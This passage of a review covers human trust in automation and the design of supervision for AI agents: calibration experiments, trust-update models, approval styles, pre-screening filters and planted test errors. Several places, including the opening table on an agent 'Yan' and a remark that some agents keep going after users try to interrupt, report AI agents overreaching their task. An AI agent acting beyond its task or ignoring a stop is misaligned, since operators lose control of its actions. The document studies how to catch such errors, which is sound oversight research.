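| Yan, AI agent | 61% (11 of 18 actions within the task) | Overreach stopped | Approval of every action, with automated review close behind |
| Yan, AI agent | 61% (11 of 18 actions within the task) | Number of prompts | Automated review, with user-written rules close behind |

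## Can operators match their trust to how reliable the automation is?

Operators usually trust a more reliable machine more, but their trust matches its reliability only roughly. It also depends on whether they could have done the task themselves and whether the machine's last mistake had consequences for them. People who say they trust a machine more are only slightly more likely to follow it.

### Right on average, wrong on windy days

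In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Trust in this sense differs from use. An operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it and use it anyway because they have too much else to do.

Trust calibration is the match between an operator's trust and what the machine can do. Operators who trust the machine too much rely on it when it is wrong, and those who trust it too little leave a good machine unused. Lee and See add two more standards, resolution and specificity.

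Resolution is how much trust changes when the machine's capability changes. Suppose one drone planner is right 75 per cent of the time and another 95 per cent, and an operator rates trust in them at 83 and 87 out of 100. Each rating is only eight points from the planner's reliability, but the ratings differ by four points while reliability differs by 20, so the operator will supervise both planners in much the same way.

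Specificity is whether an operator trusts the automation for the right functions and at the right times. An operator may have good reason to trust a planner's routes but not its fuel estimates. The planner may also do worse in some conditions. Suppose it is right 95 per cent of the time on calm days and 60 per cent on windy days, and one day in seven is windy. Its overall reliability is then 90 per cent. An operator whose trust stays at 90 per cent is perfectly calibrated on average, but trusts the planner far too much on windy days, when it makes more than half of its errors.

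Evidence is mixed on whether operators adjust their trust separately for each part of a system. In a simulated process plant, Muir and Moray (1996) found that distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to other components. Participants in Foroughi and colleagues' experiment watched more and less reliable displays about equally closely. Separate pieces of equipment may be easier to tell apart than several similar displays.

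(Comparing a trust score with a percentage of correct answers is only a convention. Someone who rates their trust at 80 does not necessarily believe that the machine is right 80 per cent of the time.)

### Trust in the machine and confidence in oneself

Much of the early evidence comes from a simulated plant for pasteurising milk. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes one experiment in which John Lee and Neville Moray had people run two pumps and a heater, each of which could be controlled automatically or manually. After ten training runs, participants completed 50 more over three days and rated their trust after each. Trust rose slowly while the pumps worked and fell sharply on the two runs when a pump failed to respond properly.

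Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that operators' use of automatic controls depended on both their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control. Operators tended to use a controller when they trusted it more than themselves, and to work by hand when they trusted themselves more. For example, an operator with trust at 70 and self-confidence at 80 would lean towards manual control. If the task became harder and self-confidence fell to 55, the same operator would lean towards the automation, even though it had not improved.

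Lee's model accounted for between 61 and 87 per cent of the variation in people's use of the three controllers. This is an impressive fit, but trust and self-confidence do not account for all of it. The model also included each person's general bias for or against automation, and time-series models of this type use earlier values, which improves the fit when people tend to repeat what they did on the previous run.

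Comparing the machine with oneself is sensible if people judge both accurately, but they tend to favour themselves. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which the automation copied the participants' behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did, yet the participants still had more confidence in themselves.

People can also be too reluctant to give up manual control. *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992) examined what operators did before severe accidents in the simulated plant. Operators switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible, but very few switched to automatic when disturbances made manual control difficult. Some kept controlling the plant manually until it failed catastrophically.

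According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a hard task may make people rely on an aid more because they doubt themselves, or less because the aid makes more visible errors. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, found no effect of difficulty on automation use in a simulated warehouse, where the harder version had not lowered people's self-confidence. In a later experiment on detecting hostile ships, automation use changed between the easiest and hardest of four levels. It also depended on how hard people felt the task was, so designers cannot predict use from the task alone.

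### What one success or failure does to trust

Yang and colleagues measured trust after every decision. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures and then completed 40 trials in which they identified which of two pictures they had seen. In each trial, they chose from memory, received advice from an aid, made a final choice, learned whether it was correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group.

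Because participants chose before seeing the advice, the experimenters knew whether each person could have managed without it.

| First choice | Aid's advice | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

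Good advice raised trust more when it corrected a person's mistake (1.9 points) than when it confirmed a right answer (1.2). Bad advice seemed to lower trust more when the person had been right at first (5.0 points) than when they had been wrong (4.2), but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

Yang and colleagues consider this pattern irrational, because the aid is equally accurate whether or not the person already knew the answer. But Lee and See define trust in terms of how far a machine will help someone reach their goals. By that definition, it is reasonable to value advice more when it corrects a mistake than when it repeats what the person already thought, because the correction helps more. However, trust then reflects the operator's skill as well as the machine's reliability, so a beginner and an expert may trust the same machine differently even after seeing the same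 record.

The effect of the outcome on trust is harder to justify. When people's first answer was right and the aid was wrong, they lost 5.0 points of trust in the aid if they followed it and 3.7 if they kept their own answer, although the aid had made the same error in both cases. An operator who stops a bad suggestion may therefore lose too little trust in the aid, even though the next bad suggestion may get through.

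By the end, average trust was 57, 74 and 82 for the aids that were right 70, 80 and 90 per cent of the time. Trust differed by 25 points across a 20-point range of reliability, which is good resolution for 40 trials that took about nine minutes. The aid's overall reliability did not noticeably change how much trust rose or fell after a single trial, so people trusted the more reliable aids more because those aids failed less often.

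These conditions were favourable because participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. At work, an operator may count an unnoticed error as a success. Programmers in the coding experiment were often highly confident when they missed silent defects.

### A model that adds up successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turned this kind of updating into a formula. Their model describes trust with a Beta distribution, a probability curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Two numbers, α and β, set its shape, and the predicted trust is its average:

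trust = α / (α + β)

Here α stands for the evidence in the machine's favour and β for the evidence against it. Each success adds a fixed weight to α, and each failure adds a separate fixed weight to β. The starting values and the two weights differ from person to person.

Suppose an operator starts with α and β both at 5, so trust is 0.50. Each success adds 1 to α, and each failure adds 3 to β. After nine successes and one failure, α is 5 + 9 = 14 and β is 5 + 3 = 8. Trust is then 14 / 22, or about 0.64, although the machine has been right nine times out of ten.

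With more experience the starting values stop mattering, and trust settles at

long-run trust = r × wₛ / [r × wₛ + (1 − r) × w_f]

where r is the reliability, wₛ the weight of a success and w_f the weight of a failure. For a machine that is 90 per cent reliable, this gives 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75. This operator will never trust the machine as much as its record deserves, however long they work together. If the two weights were equal, trust would settle at exactly 0.90.

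A failure weight of 3 is probably too high for most of the people in the picture experiment:

| Reliability | Long-run trust if a failure weighs 3 | Trust after 40 trials in Yang and colleagues' experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| 80% | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| 90% | 0.75 | 0.82 |

If people's trust had settled by then, a failure weight between about 1.4 and 2 would reproduce the measured scores.

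Researchers often say that failures affect trust more than successes do, and in the picture experiment one failure lowered trust roughly three times as much as one success raised it. That alone doesn't show that people give failures too much weight, because the same pattern can appear in someone who weighs both equally. If that person has α at 45 and β at 5, trust is 0.90. A success raises it by 0.002 and a failure lowers it by 0.018, nine times as much, because a failure is much more surprising. Better evidence of a bias comes from Guo and Yang, who fitted the model to individuals and found that the failure weight was generally larger than the success weight.

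The model was tested on 39 people who had each completed 100 trials with four simulated drones that looked for threats. Its typical error in predicting trust was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's time-series model. The test was fairly easy, because the model received each person's own trust ratings for the first ten trials and one more rating every ten trials after that. With a new rating only every 25 trials, the error rose to 0.085.

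The model also failed for some people. Guo and Yang call those who fitted it "Bayesian decision makers", but they also found "oscillators", whose trust swung widely, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low. Four of the 39 participants almost always reported very low trust. Displaying the machine's record is unlikely to calibrate the trust of people who ignore it.

Trust can rise too high when operators miss errors. Suppose the operator in the example notices only three of every ten errors and counts the rest as successes. The 90 per cent reliable machine then appears to be right 97 per cent of the time, and trust settles at 0.97 / (0.97 + 0.09), or 0.92. If the operator noticed every error, the extra weight given to failures would keep trust below the machine's actual reliability, but missing most of them raises it above that level. Muir and Moray found that people monitored automation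 less when they trusted it more, so rising trust may lead operators to miss even more errors.

The model counts successes and failures but leaves out their order, which in practice affects how much people end up trusting a machine. Lee and See cite an experiment by Fox and Boehm-Davis in which a machine that started out unreliable earned less trust even after it improved. This may be partly because people stop using a machine they distrust, so they don't see it get better.

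The model also assumes that the machine's reliability never changes. After 90 successes and ten failures, the trust of the operator in the example is 0.73, and one more failure lowers it by less than 0.02. If a software update then made the planner wrong half the time, trust would still be 0.67 after ten more routes, although it should eventually fall to 0.25. Someone who updated trust this way would adjust too slowly to changes in AI agents, whose developers often replace the underlying model.

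### What brings trust closer to reliability?

The simplest remedy is to tell operators how reliable the machine is. Lee and See describe an experiment in which pilots who knew that a display predicting aircraft movements was imperfect divided their attention better between its predictions and the raw data. In another, the brightness of each source of information showed how reliable it was, and people gave more weight to the reliable ones. But people also believe false information about reliability. In a 1995 experiment, frequent false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but a rumour that false alarms were rarer than they were counteracted this.

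Knowing how a machine fails may help operators as much as knowing how often it fails. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable effects reduced trust more than a large, constant one. An operator can correct for a fuel gauge that always reads ten litres too high, but not for one that is sometimes off by two litres in either direction.

Explanations can raise trust without matching it better to the automation's reliability. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Mary Dzindolet and colleagues found that people at first expected an automated aid to perform well. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid unless they had learned why it might err. The explanation increased their trust and reliance even when the aid was not reliable enough to justify it. Designers who measure only whether an explanation raises trust could therefore miss that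 it leads people to rely too much on the aid.

People may also abandon a machine that is better than the alternative. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to choose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. People who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. One possible reason is that numerical forecasts are almost never exactly right, so people who count every inexact forecast as a failure will think that even a good model nearly always fails.

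People in the gauge experiments relied too much on automation instead, but they were busy with other tasks. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' study had nothing else to do, and they saw the model's errors.

Language models make this harder because their fluent answers can sound certain even when they are wrong. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people who read a model's explanations generally overestimated how accurate its answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people estimated its accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The second improvement matters more for supervision, because operators have to decide which answers to reject. A general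 warning that the model makes mistakes might correct their average estimate, but it would not help them make that decision.

In another 2025 experiment, *As Confidence Aligns*, Jingshu Li and colleagues found that people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the confidence that an AI displayed. The effect could persist after the AI was gone, though immediate feedback on whether decisions were correct reduced it. If operators decide whether to rely on a machine by comparing their trust in it with their confidence in themselves, a confidence display may therefore change both.

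Researchers can also mismeasure trust calibration by asking people whether their trust is appropriate. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* measured it this way, without data on how well the systems performed. People who trust a bad system are likely to think their trust is justified, so researchers can detect the mismatch only by comparing that trust with the system's record.

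### Do trust ratings predict what people override?

Many designers assume that operators match their trust to how reliable the automation is. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) built a system that infers a person's trust from whether they follow its advice, then shows more or less information to adjust that trust. Participants searched buildings for gunmen with advice from a robot. Searching took seven seconds in heavy armour and three in light armour, but anyone who met a gunman while wearing light armour lost 20 seconds.

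These times show why trust and behaviour can differ. If the robot reports that a building is safe and there is a chance p that it is wrong, light armour takes 3 + 20p seconds on average. That is less than seven seconds only if p is below 0.2. A person who trusts the report to be right 75 per cent of the time should therefore reject the advice, and one who trusts it 85 per cent should follow it. If meeting a gunman added 40 seconds instead of 20, both should reject it, even though their trust had not changed.

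Patton collected published correlations between people's trust ratings and how much they followed or used automation. The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71 and averaged 0.15, so trust explained only about 2 per cent of the differences between people.

This seems to conflict with the pasteurisation experiments. Muir and Moray reported a high correlation between trust and use, but Patton's list includes two correlations from their work, 0.71 and −0.16, each from only six people. For Lee and Moray's experiment, it gives three weak negative correlations from 18 people, yet Lee's model, based on trust and self-confidence, predicted use well. Both findings can be true because Patton compared different people, while Lee followed the same people over time. Someone who always gives high trust ratings may use the automation no more than someone who always gives low ones, but both may use it less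 after their own trust falls. A single survey of a workforce would then be a poor guide to who overrides most, though repeated ratings from one operator might still be useful.

Trust and behaviour also respond differently to reliability. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, found that higher reliability raised trust ratings about twice as fast as it raised people's use of automation. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, found a different pattern. Eighty people judged whether pictures contained more blue or more orange, then saw an aid's answer and could change their own. Over 300 trials the aid went from 50 to 100 per cent reliable for half of them, and from 100 to 50 for the others. Average trust stayed flat in both groups, but people switched to the aid's answer more often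 as it improved and less often as it got worse. (Neither trend was significant by itself, but the difference between them was.)

People might do this without noticing any change in the aid. An aid that is always right disagrees only with people's wrong answers, which they probably feel less sure of. An aid that is right half the time also contradicts many of their correct answers. Suppose someone is right 80 per cent of the time alone, and switches to the aid's answer in 60 per cent of disagreements when wrong and 30 per cent when right. With the perfect aid, this person switches in 60 per cent of disagreements. With the 50 per cent aid, the person is right in four out of five disagreements, so the rate falls to 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 30, or 36 per cent, even if their trust in the aid has not changed.

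The gap between trust and behaviour also appears with conversational AI. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites an experiment by Schmitt and colleagues in which people answered comprehension questions with help from a chatbot. The trust they reported differed substantially from how they used its answers. When experienced users of a coding agent let more of its actions run without approval, they may trust it more or just be tired of approval prompts.

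Trust may predict checking somewhat better than it predicts use. In the few studies that Patton found with eye-movement data, the average correlation between trust and monitoring was −0.31, so people who trusted the automation more tended to look at it less. However, people who look less do not necessarily catch fewer errors. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that used a questionnaire to measure people's general tendency to become complacent about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, high scorers caught 53 per cent of its failures and low scorers caught 19 per cent.

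## How should supervision be designed so that errors are caught?

No single measure reliably makes operators catch errors. The more promising ones reduce the number of cases an operator has to judge, or let the operator experience failures before failures have serious consequences. Researchers have tested few measures by planting errors and counting how many people intervene. Many recommendations for AI agents are supported only by argument.

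| Measure | Evidence on catching errors | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Match the style to the stakes | No test of the rule as a whole | Operators may forget which style applies |
| Ask about plans or consequential steps | No clear gain from adding questions about plans | Mistakes in steps that nobody reviews |
| Have operators judge first | People follow fewer wrong suggestions, but do no better overall | Time, and people like it less |
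| Show trainees failures | More checking, and probably fewer missed errors | Training time; the effect may fade |
| Show evidence for checking | Faster detection, but no more errors caught | False confidence |
| Shift control with workload | Better task performance; catch rates mostly unmeasured | Extra work and confusion about settings |
| Screen actions before review | About as many errors caught with fewer prompts, in one experiment | Errors that the screening misses never reach a person |
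| Plant errors | Measures the catch rate; effect on it unknown | Extra reviews and workplace surveillance |

### Matching the style to the action

Requiring a person's approval before the system acts suits actions that could do serious harm and can wait, while letting the system act unless a person objects suits actions that are urgent or easy to undo. A coding agent could therefore edit files without asking in a project that keeps old versions, but ask before emailing a customer.

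Designers also have to check that an operator's "stop" takes effect in time. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies failures in people's interactions with agents, points out that users may regain control only after a consequential action has begun or finished. Some agents may continue after the user tries to interrupt them. An agent can also carry an early mistake through many later steps. If it confuses two folders, copies the wrong one as a backup and then asks permission to delete the original, the deletion will look safe to an operator who did not see the copying.

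Sometimes a designer can instead reduce the consequences of a mistake. If an email program holds each message for five minutes before sending it, the user has time to cancel an action that would otherwise be irreversible.

These rules are sensible, but the experiments on consent and exception mostly applied one style to a whole task, so they don't show whether varying the style with the stakes catches more errors. Operators may also lose track of which setting applies when styles are mixed, as the Air Force drone experiments suggested. A few clearly marked categories are therefore likely to work better than a separate setting for every kind of action.

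### Asking about plans and consequential steps

Experienced developers already put much of their effort into planning. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports on interviews held in July and August 2025 with 17 of them, 12 at the same technology company. Before starting an agent, the developers set limits, such as a list of things it must never delete. They then drafted a plan with it and split the work into small pieces, partly to make the results easier to review. They relied mainly on reviewing the result and rarely watched the agent work, perhaps because small tasks finished quickly.

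Many also treated the plan as a substitute for that review. They assumed the agent had followed a good plan, so they paid little attention to what it did in between. This is risky because a plan can reveal that the agent has misunderstood the goal, but not that it later made a mistake in carrying out the plan.

Users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than single commands, but their rejection rate doesn't show how many bad plans they catch. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether asking people questions about a plan helps them catch errors. Each of the 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks. Three of the tasks each contained one planted error, such as a flawed step. Before deciding whether to accept the work, one group identified the plan's assumptions, another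 considered what would happen if a step changed, and a third did both. A control group answered no questions.

The paper's summary recommends the questions about assumptions as the most effective way to reduce overreliance (here, accepting flawed work). But the group that answered them did significantly better than the "what if" group, not the control group. An analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks found lower accuracy with the assumption questions than with no questions. The experiment therefore gives little reason to add such questions to plans. People's opinions didn't reliably show which questions worked either, since they found the "what if" questions more helpful although the group that answered those accepted the most flawed work.

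Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose two other ways to save attention. The agent could stop for an explicit check only before a consequential step, ideally offering the reviewer several options. It could also finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, so that the reviewer can see how they fit. The paper does not test either proposal on planted errors.

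Reviewing work in batches leaves one problem. The interviewed developers complained that whenever an agent fixed a mistake, they felt they had to reread everything in case it had also changed something else. A display of the changes since the last review would help, if it is based on the files themselves and not on the agent's description of its work.

### Judging before seeing the suggestion

People who see a suggestion before judging a case tend to be influenced by it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways to make people think for themselves. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to choose first and could then change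 their answer, had to click a button to see the suggestion, or had to wait 30 seconds for it.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion after a choice, click or wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Identified it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The three measures together reduced how often people followed a wrong suggestion, but people still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI. The measures also brought no clear overall gain. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people were right about 67 per cent of the time with the measures, compared with 72 per cent when they saw its suggestion immediately. The extra independence seems to have led them to reject some good advice.

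The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that choosing first works better than clicking or waiting. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that follows user ratings may remove the measures that work. The benefit was clearer among people who enjoy demanding thought. The share of the AI's wrong suggestions that they followed fell from 77 to 57 per cent, while the drop among the others, from 50 to 37 per cent, was not significant.

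Making a judgment before seeing the machine's suggestion takes time, because the operator does part of the machine's work. A drone operator could sketch a rough route before seeing the planner's version, but nobody can predict each of an agent's several hundred commands. A reviewer might instead write down beforehand what the finished work has to do. This also has limits, because people in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* often changed their idea of a good result once they saw what the agent had found.

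### Letting trainees meet failures

Trainees who have never seen an aid fail have little reason to check it. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested whether exposing trainees to failures would help, using 24 people who ran a simulated process plant with a diagnostic aid. Those who saw rare failures of the aid during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. More checking does not guarantee that more errors are caught, but in the later life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students who had already seen a wrong diagnosis were also less likely to accept another.

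The effect may not last or carry over to other kinds of error. One AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues in an interview that finding an invented citation "snapped me out of it". But in their coding experiment, programmers resolved 40 per cent of the silent defects that came after a visible failure in the same round and 39 per cent of those that came before one. People may learn from a failed test to respond to failed tests, which doesn't help them with defects in code that passes. Training should therefore include errors that look like good work, and show trainees afterwards what they missed.

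Feedback can improve people's checking without making them more realistic about how well they check. The programmers found more silent defects after seeing their first-round results, but their average confidence on such tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5.

Operators also need enough skill to recognise an error. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, which takes working time. The advice is plausible, because students in the life-support study who had left repairs to the aid were worse at making repairs without it. But nobody has shown how much practice a reviewer of AI agents needs.

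### Showing evidence that a person can check

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, that show how hard it is to display an agent's work well. The agent searched the web and recorded its steps in text and screenshots. In the first study, people asked it how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and guessed it. Three people noticed the guess, but none of them worked out the correct answer.

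The researchers then tried three summaries of finished tasks. People recognised 39 per cent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent with a short text that linked to the agent's sources, and 65 per cent with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the ranking is uncertain. But people's explanations support it, since many who accepted a wrong answer wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a reasonable process can still include an error such as a wrong price.

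In the last study, the researchers compared the agent's ordinary record with a checklist linked to the relevant text and screenshots. Overall accuracy was 77 per cent with the checklist and 73 per cent with the ordinary record. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either one, and that the small gain came from rejecting two fewer correct answers. When people caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds to find it with the checklist, compared with 271 with the ordinary record. When they missed one, they were more confident with the checklist, at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6.

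The checklist's green ticks may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's own record, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement in the catch rate. Still, it shows why designers should measure how many errors people catch, not just speed or satisfaction.

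Reviewers need evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's account, such as the web page itself, the changed file or the result of a test the agent didn't write. They also need to know what the agent assumed and what it failed to find, and several participants asked for this information. If an agent writes both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can affect both, so passing tests don't prove that the code is correct, although the interviewed developers often treated them as proof.

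### Shifting control as workload changes

An operator who can supervise well when the workload is light may be unable to when it is heavy. In adaptive automation, the machine adjusts its share of the work in response to events, the operator's performance or signs of strain, whereas in adaptable automation the operator decides how much the machine does.

Ruff and Calhoun describe several Air Force experiments in which one person supervised simulated drones and analysed their pictures. The computer took over more of the picture analysis when the person's performance fell and returned work when it recovered. People did better on this task and others than they did with a fixed level of automation, and they preferred the changing level.

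The first version tended to leave people with a lot of automation, because they performed well with its help and seldom did badly enough to get work back. The researchers then made it easier to get work back, and people's speed and accuracy still improved. But in a further experiment with 24 people, changes based on performance worked no better than changes on a timer. The benefit may come partly from the change itself, which could renew attention, as alternating reliability did in the gauge experiment.

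When the operators chose the level of automation themselves, they noticed changes elsewhere on the screen slightly more often but took slightly longer over the pictures, because managing the automation was an extra task. Strongly extraverted operators preferred a level that acted unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted operators preferred one that waited for their consent. An operator's choice is therefore not a reliable sign of how much help they need.

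Zhou and Liao (2022), in *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support*, also cite research showing that people tend to be overconfident and inaccurate about their own performance and workload. An automatic switch avoids this problem but needs another measure of how the operator is doing. Outside a laboratory, nobody knows at the time which errors an operator is missing, so Zhou and Liao explored whether brain activity could predict how well the operator was performing.

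These experiments mostly measured speed and accuracy on the operator's own tasks, so they do not show whether people caught more of the machine's errors. There is reason to doubt it, because in a related experiment, participants with a high level of automation missed a route error after a series of correct routes. Giving the machine more work when the operator is busy may both relieve the operator and reduce checking. Breaks and shorter shifts, which Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also propose, avoid that problem but require more staff.

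### Screening actions before a person sees them

A filter can examine every action and pass only the suspicious ones to a person. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. The filter flags 90 per cent of the harmful actions and 2 per cent of the harmless ones, so the reviewer sees

0.90 × 10 + 0.02 × 990 = 9 + 19.8 = 28.8 actions

About 31 per cent of the actions the filter flags are harmful, compared with 1 per cent of all actions. The filter flags nine of the ten harmful actions. If the reviewer stops 70 per cent of those nine, 2.7 get through. The tenth also gets through because no one reviews it, which brings the total to 3.7.

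| Arrangement | Actions the reviewer sees | Harmful actions that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer sees everything and stops 70% of harmful actions | 1,000 | 3.0 |
| Reviewer sees everything and stops 14% | 1,000 | 8.6 |
| Filter, then reviewer who stops 70% | about 29 | 3.7 |
| Filter blocks everything it flags | none | 1.0 |

The filter and reviewer together stop 0.90 × 0.70, or 63 per cent, of the harmful actions, so the filter improves safety whenever a person who sees every action would catch less than 63 per cent. A tireless reviewer who kept catching 70 per cent would do slightly better without the filter, but the testers in Anthropic's study were far below that, refusing about 14 per cent of planted dangerous commands.

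Reviewers should judge better after screening, for two reasons. First, they have more time for each case. Reviewing 1,000 actions at one minute each takes almost 17 hours, while reviewing 29 at ten minutes each takes less than five. Second, harmful actions are no longer rare among the cases they review. By the formula in the section on reliability, a careful operator with a d′ of 2, for whom both kinds of mistake are equally bad, should stop about 10 per cent of harmful actions when 1 per cent of actions are harmful, but about 73 per cent when 31 per cent are. The 73 per cent estimate may be too high, because the harmless actions that the filter flags probably look suspicious to people as well.

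The last row of the table shows what the reviewer contributes. If the system blocked every flagged action, only one harmful action would pass, but about 20 harmless ones would be blocked. A reviewer who correctly approves 90 per cent of those harmless actions would let about 18 of them proceed, but would also let 2.7 harmful ones through. Using a reviewer is therefore better than automatic blocking only if a harmful action does less than about 6.6 times as much damage as a needless block. For more dangerous actions, automatic blocking would be better, perhaps with a way to appeal.

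The mix of flagged actions also changes with the error rate. If only one action in 1,000 were harmful, the same filter would flag about 21 actions. Only 4 per cent of those would be harmful, so the reviewer would again be approving almost everything.

The automated review results in Yan's experiment support the general idea, but the reviewing model caught all the overreach, so the experiment doesn't show how people behave when a filter misses some. People may stop looking for anything the filter hasn't flagged, as they do when an alarm stays silent.

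### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

Approval rates don't show whether reviewers are catching errors. To find out, a company can plant known errors among the real requests, as Anthropic did with its testers, and block them from taking effect. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend such "canaries" and suggest that an employer could respond to a miss by giving the reviewer a break, a different task or more training.

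Measuring one reviewer's catch rate takes a long time, even when errors are planted often. If a programmer reviews 50 requests a day and one in 100 is a planted error, collecting the about 92 errors needed for a reasonably precise rate would take 184 working days. A team of 20 would encounter that many planted errors in just over nine days, but the result would describe the team and not any one member. Because the estimate requires so many errors, a single miss is weak evidence that a particular reviewer is careless.

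Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. If they are too obvious, the measured catch rate will be too high, and if reviewers learn to recognise them, the rate will be a poor measure of how often real errors are caught. Planting errors may keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare, but it adds work and may lead to more needless overrides.

Signs of attention that are easier to measure can mislead. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, time did distinguish success from failure, but typing would have been a poor measure of attention. Programmers were not typing for about 62 per cent of the time they spent on silent defects they resolved, compared with about 43 per cent for those they missed.

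Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi acknowledge that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance. If employers use the data to judge performance, reviewers may leave a request open for longer without reading it. Incentives matter as much as the measurements, since a programmer whose bonus depends on the number of finished tasks has good reason to approve quickly.

Measuring how often users catch errors could also protect the agent's later training. If a developer treats approvals as evidence of good work, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training may produce agents whose mistakes are harder to notice. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe this feedback loop as a risk but have not observed it in a particular product.

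### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

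These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. An ordinary coding agent is not high-risk merely because it acts on its own.

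Making supervisors aware of automation bias is unlikely to be enough to catch errors, since reminders to verify did little for the students in Skitka's experiments. Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't set a minimum share of errors that supervisors must catch. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, it generally requires two people to confirm a match separately. Adding a second crew member made no difference in Skitka's study, but those pairs worked together, so separate checks might do better.

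In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues against relying on rules that require people to oversee algorithms. He says most research finds that people can't do this reliably, so the rules don't provide the protection they are meant to. They may also do harm, because requiring human oversight makes a flawed system look acceptable and reduces the pressure on those who sell and adopt it. When the system then makes a mistake, the person who was supposed to catch it can be blamed. Green proposes that government agencies show that an algorithm is appropriate, and that the planned oversight works, before they adopt it.

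Imperfect oversight may still be better than none, since even careless reviewers stop some wrong suggestions. The Act also imposes other duties alongside Article 14, including rules on accuracy and risk management, so human oversight need not excuse a bad system. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi share Green's doubts about present practice, but conclude that developers and employers should give overseers much better support.

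This reply works if the system stays the same, but Green is concerned that the promise of oversight changes which systems agencies adopt. Suppose a benefits office's software makes 10 harmful decisions a month and a reviewer stops 35 per cent of them, so 6.5 get through. If confidence in the reviewer leads the office to choose cheaper software that makes 16 harmful decisions a month, 10.4 get through, more than the 10 from the better software with no reviewer. An agency can rule this out only if it measures both the software's error rate and the reviewer's catch rate before it chooses.
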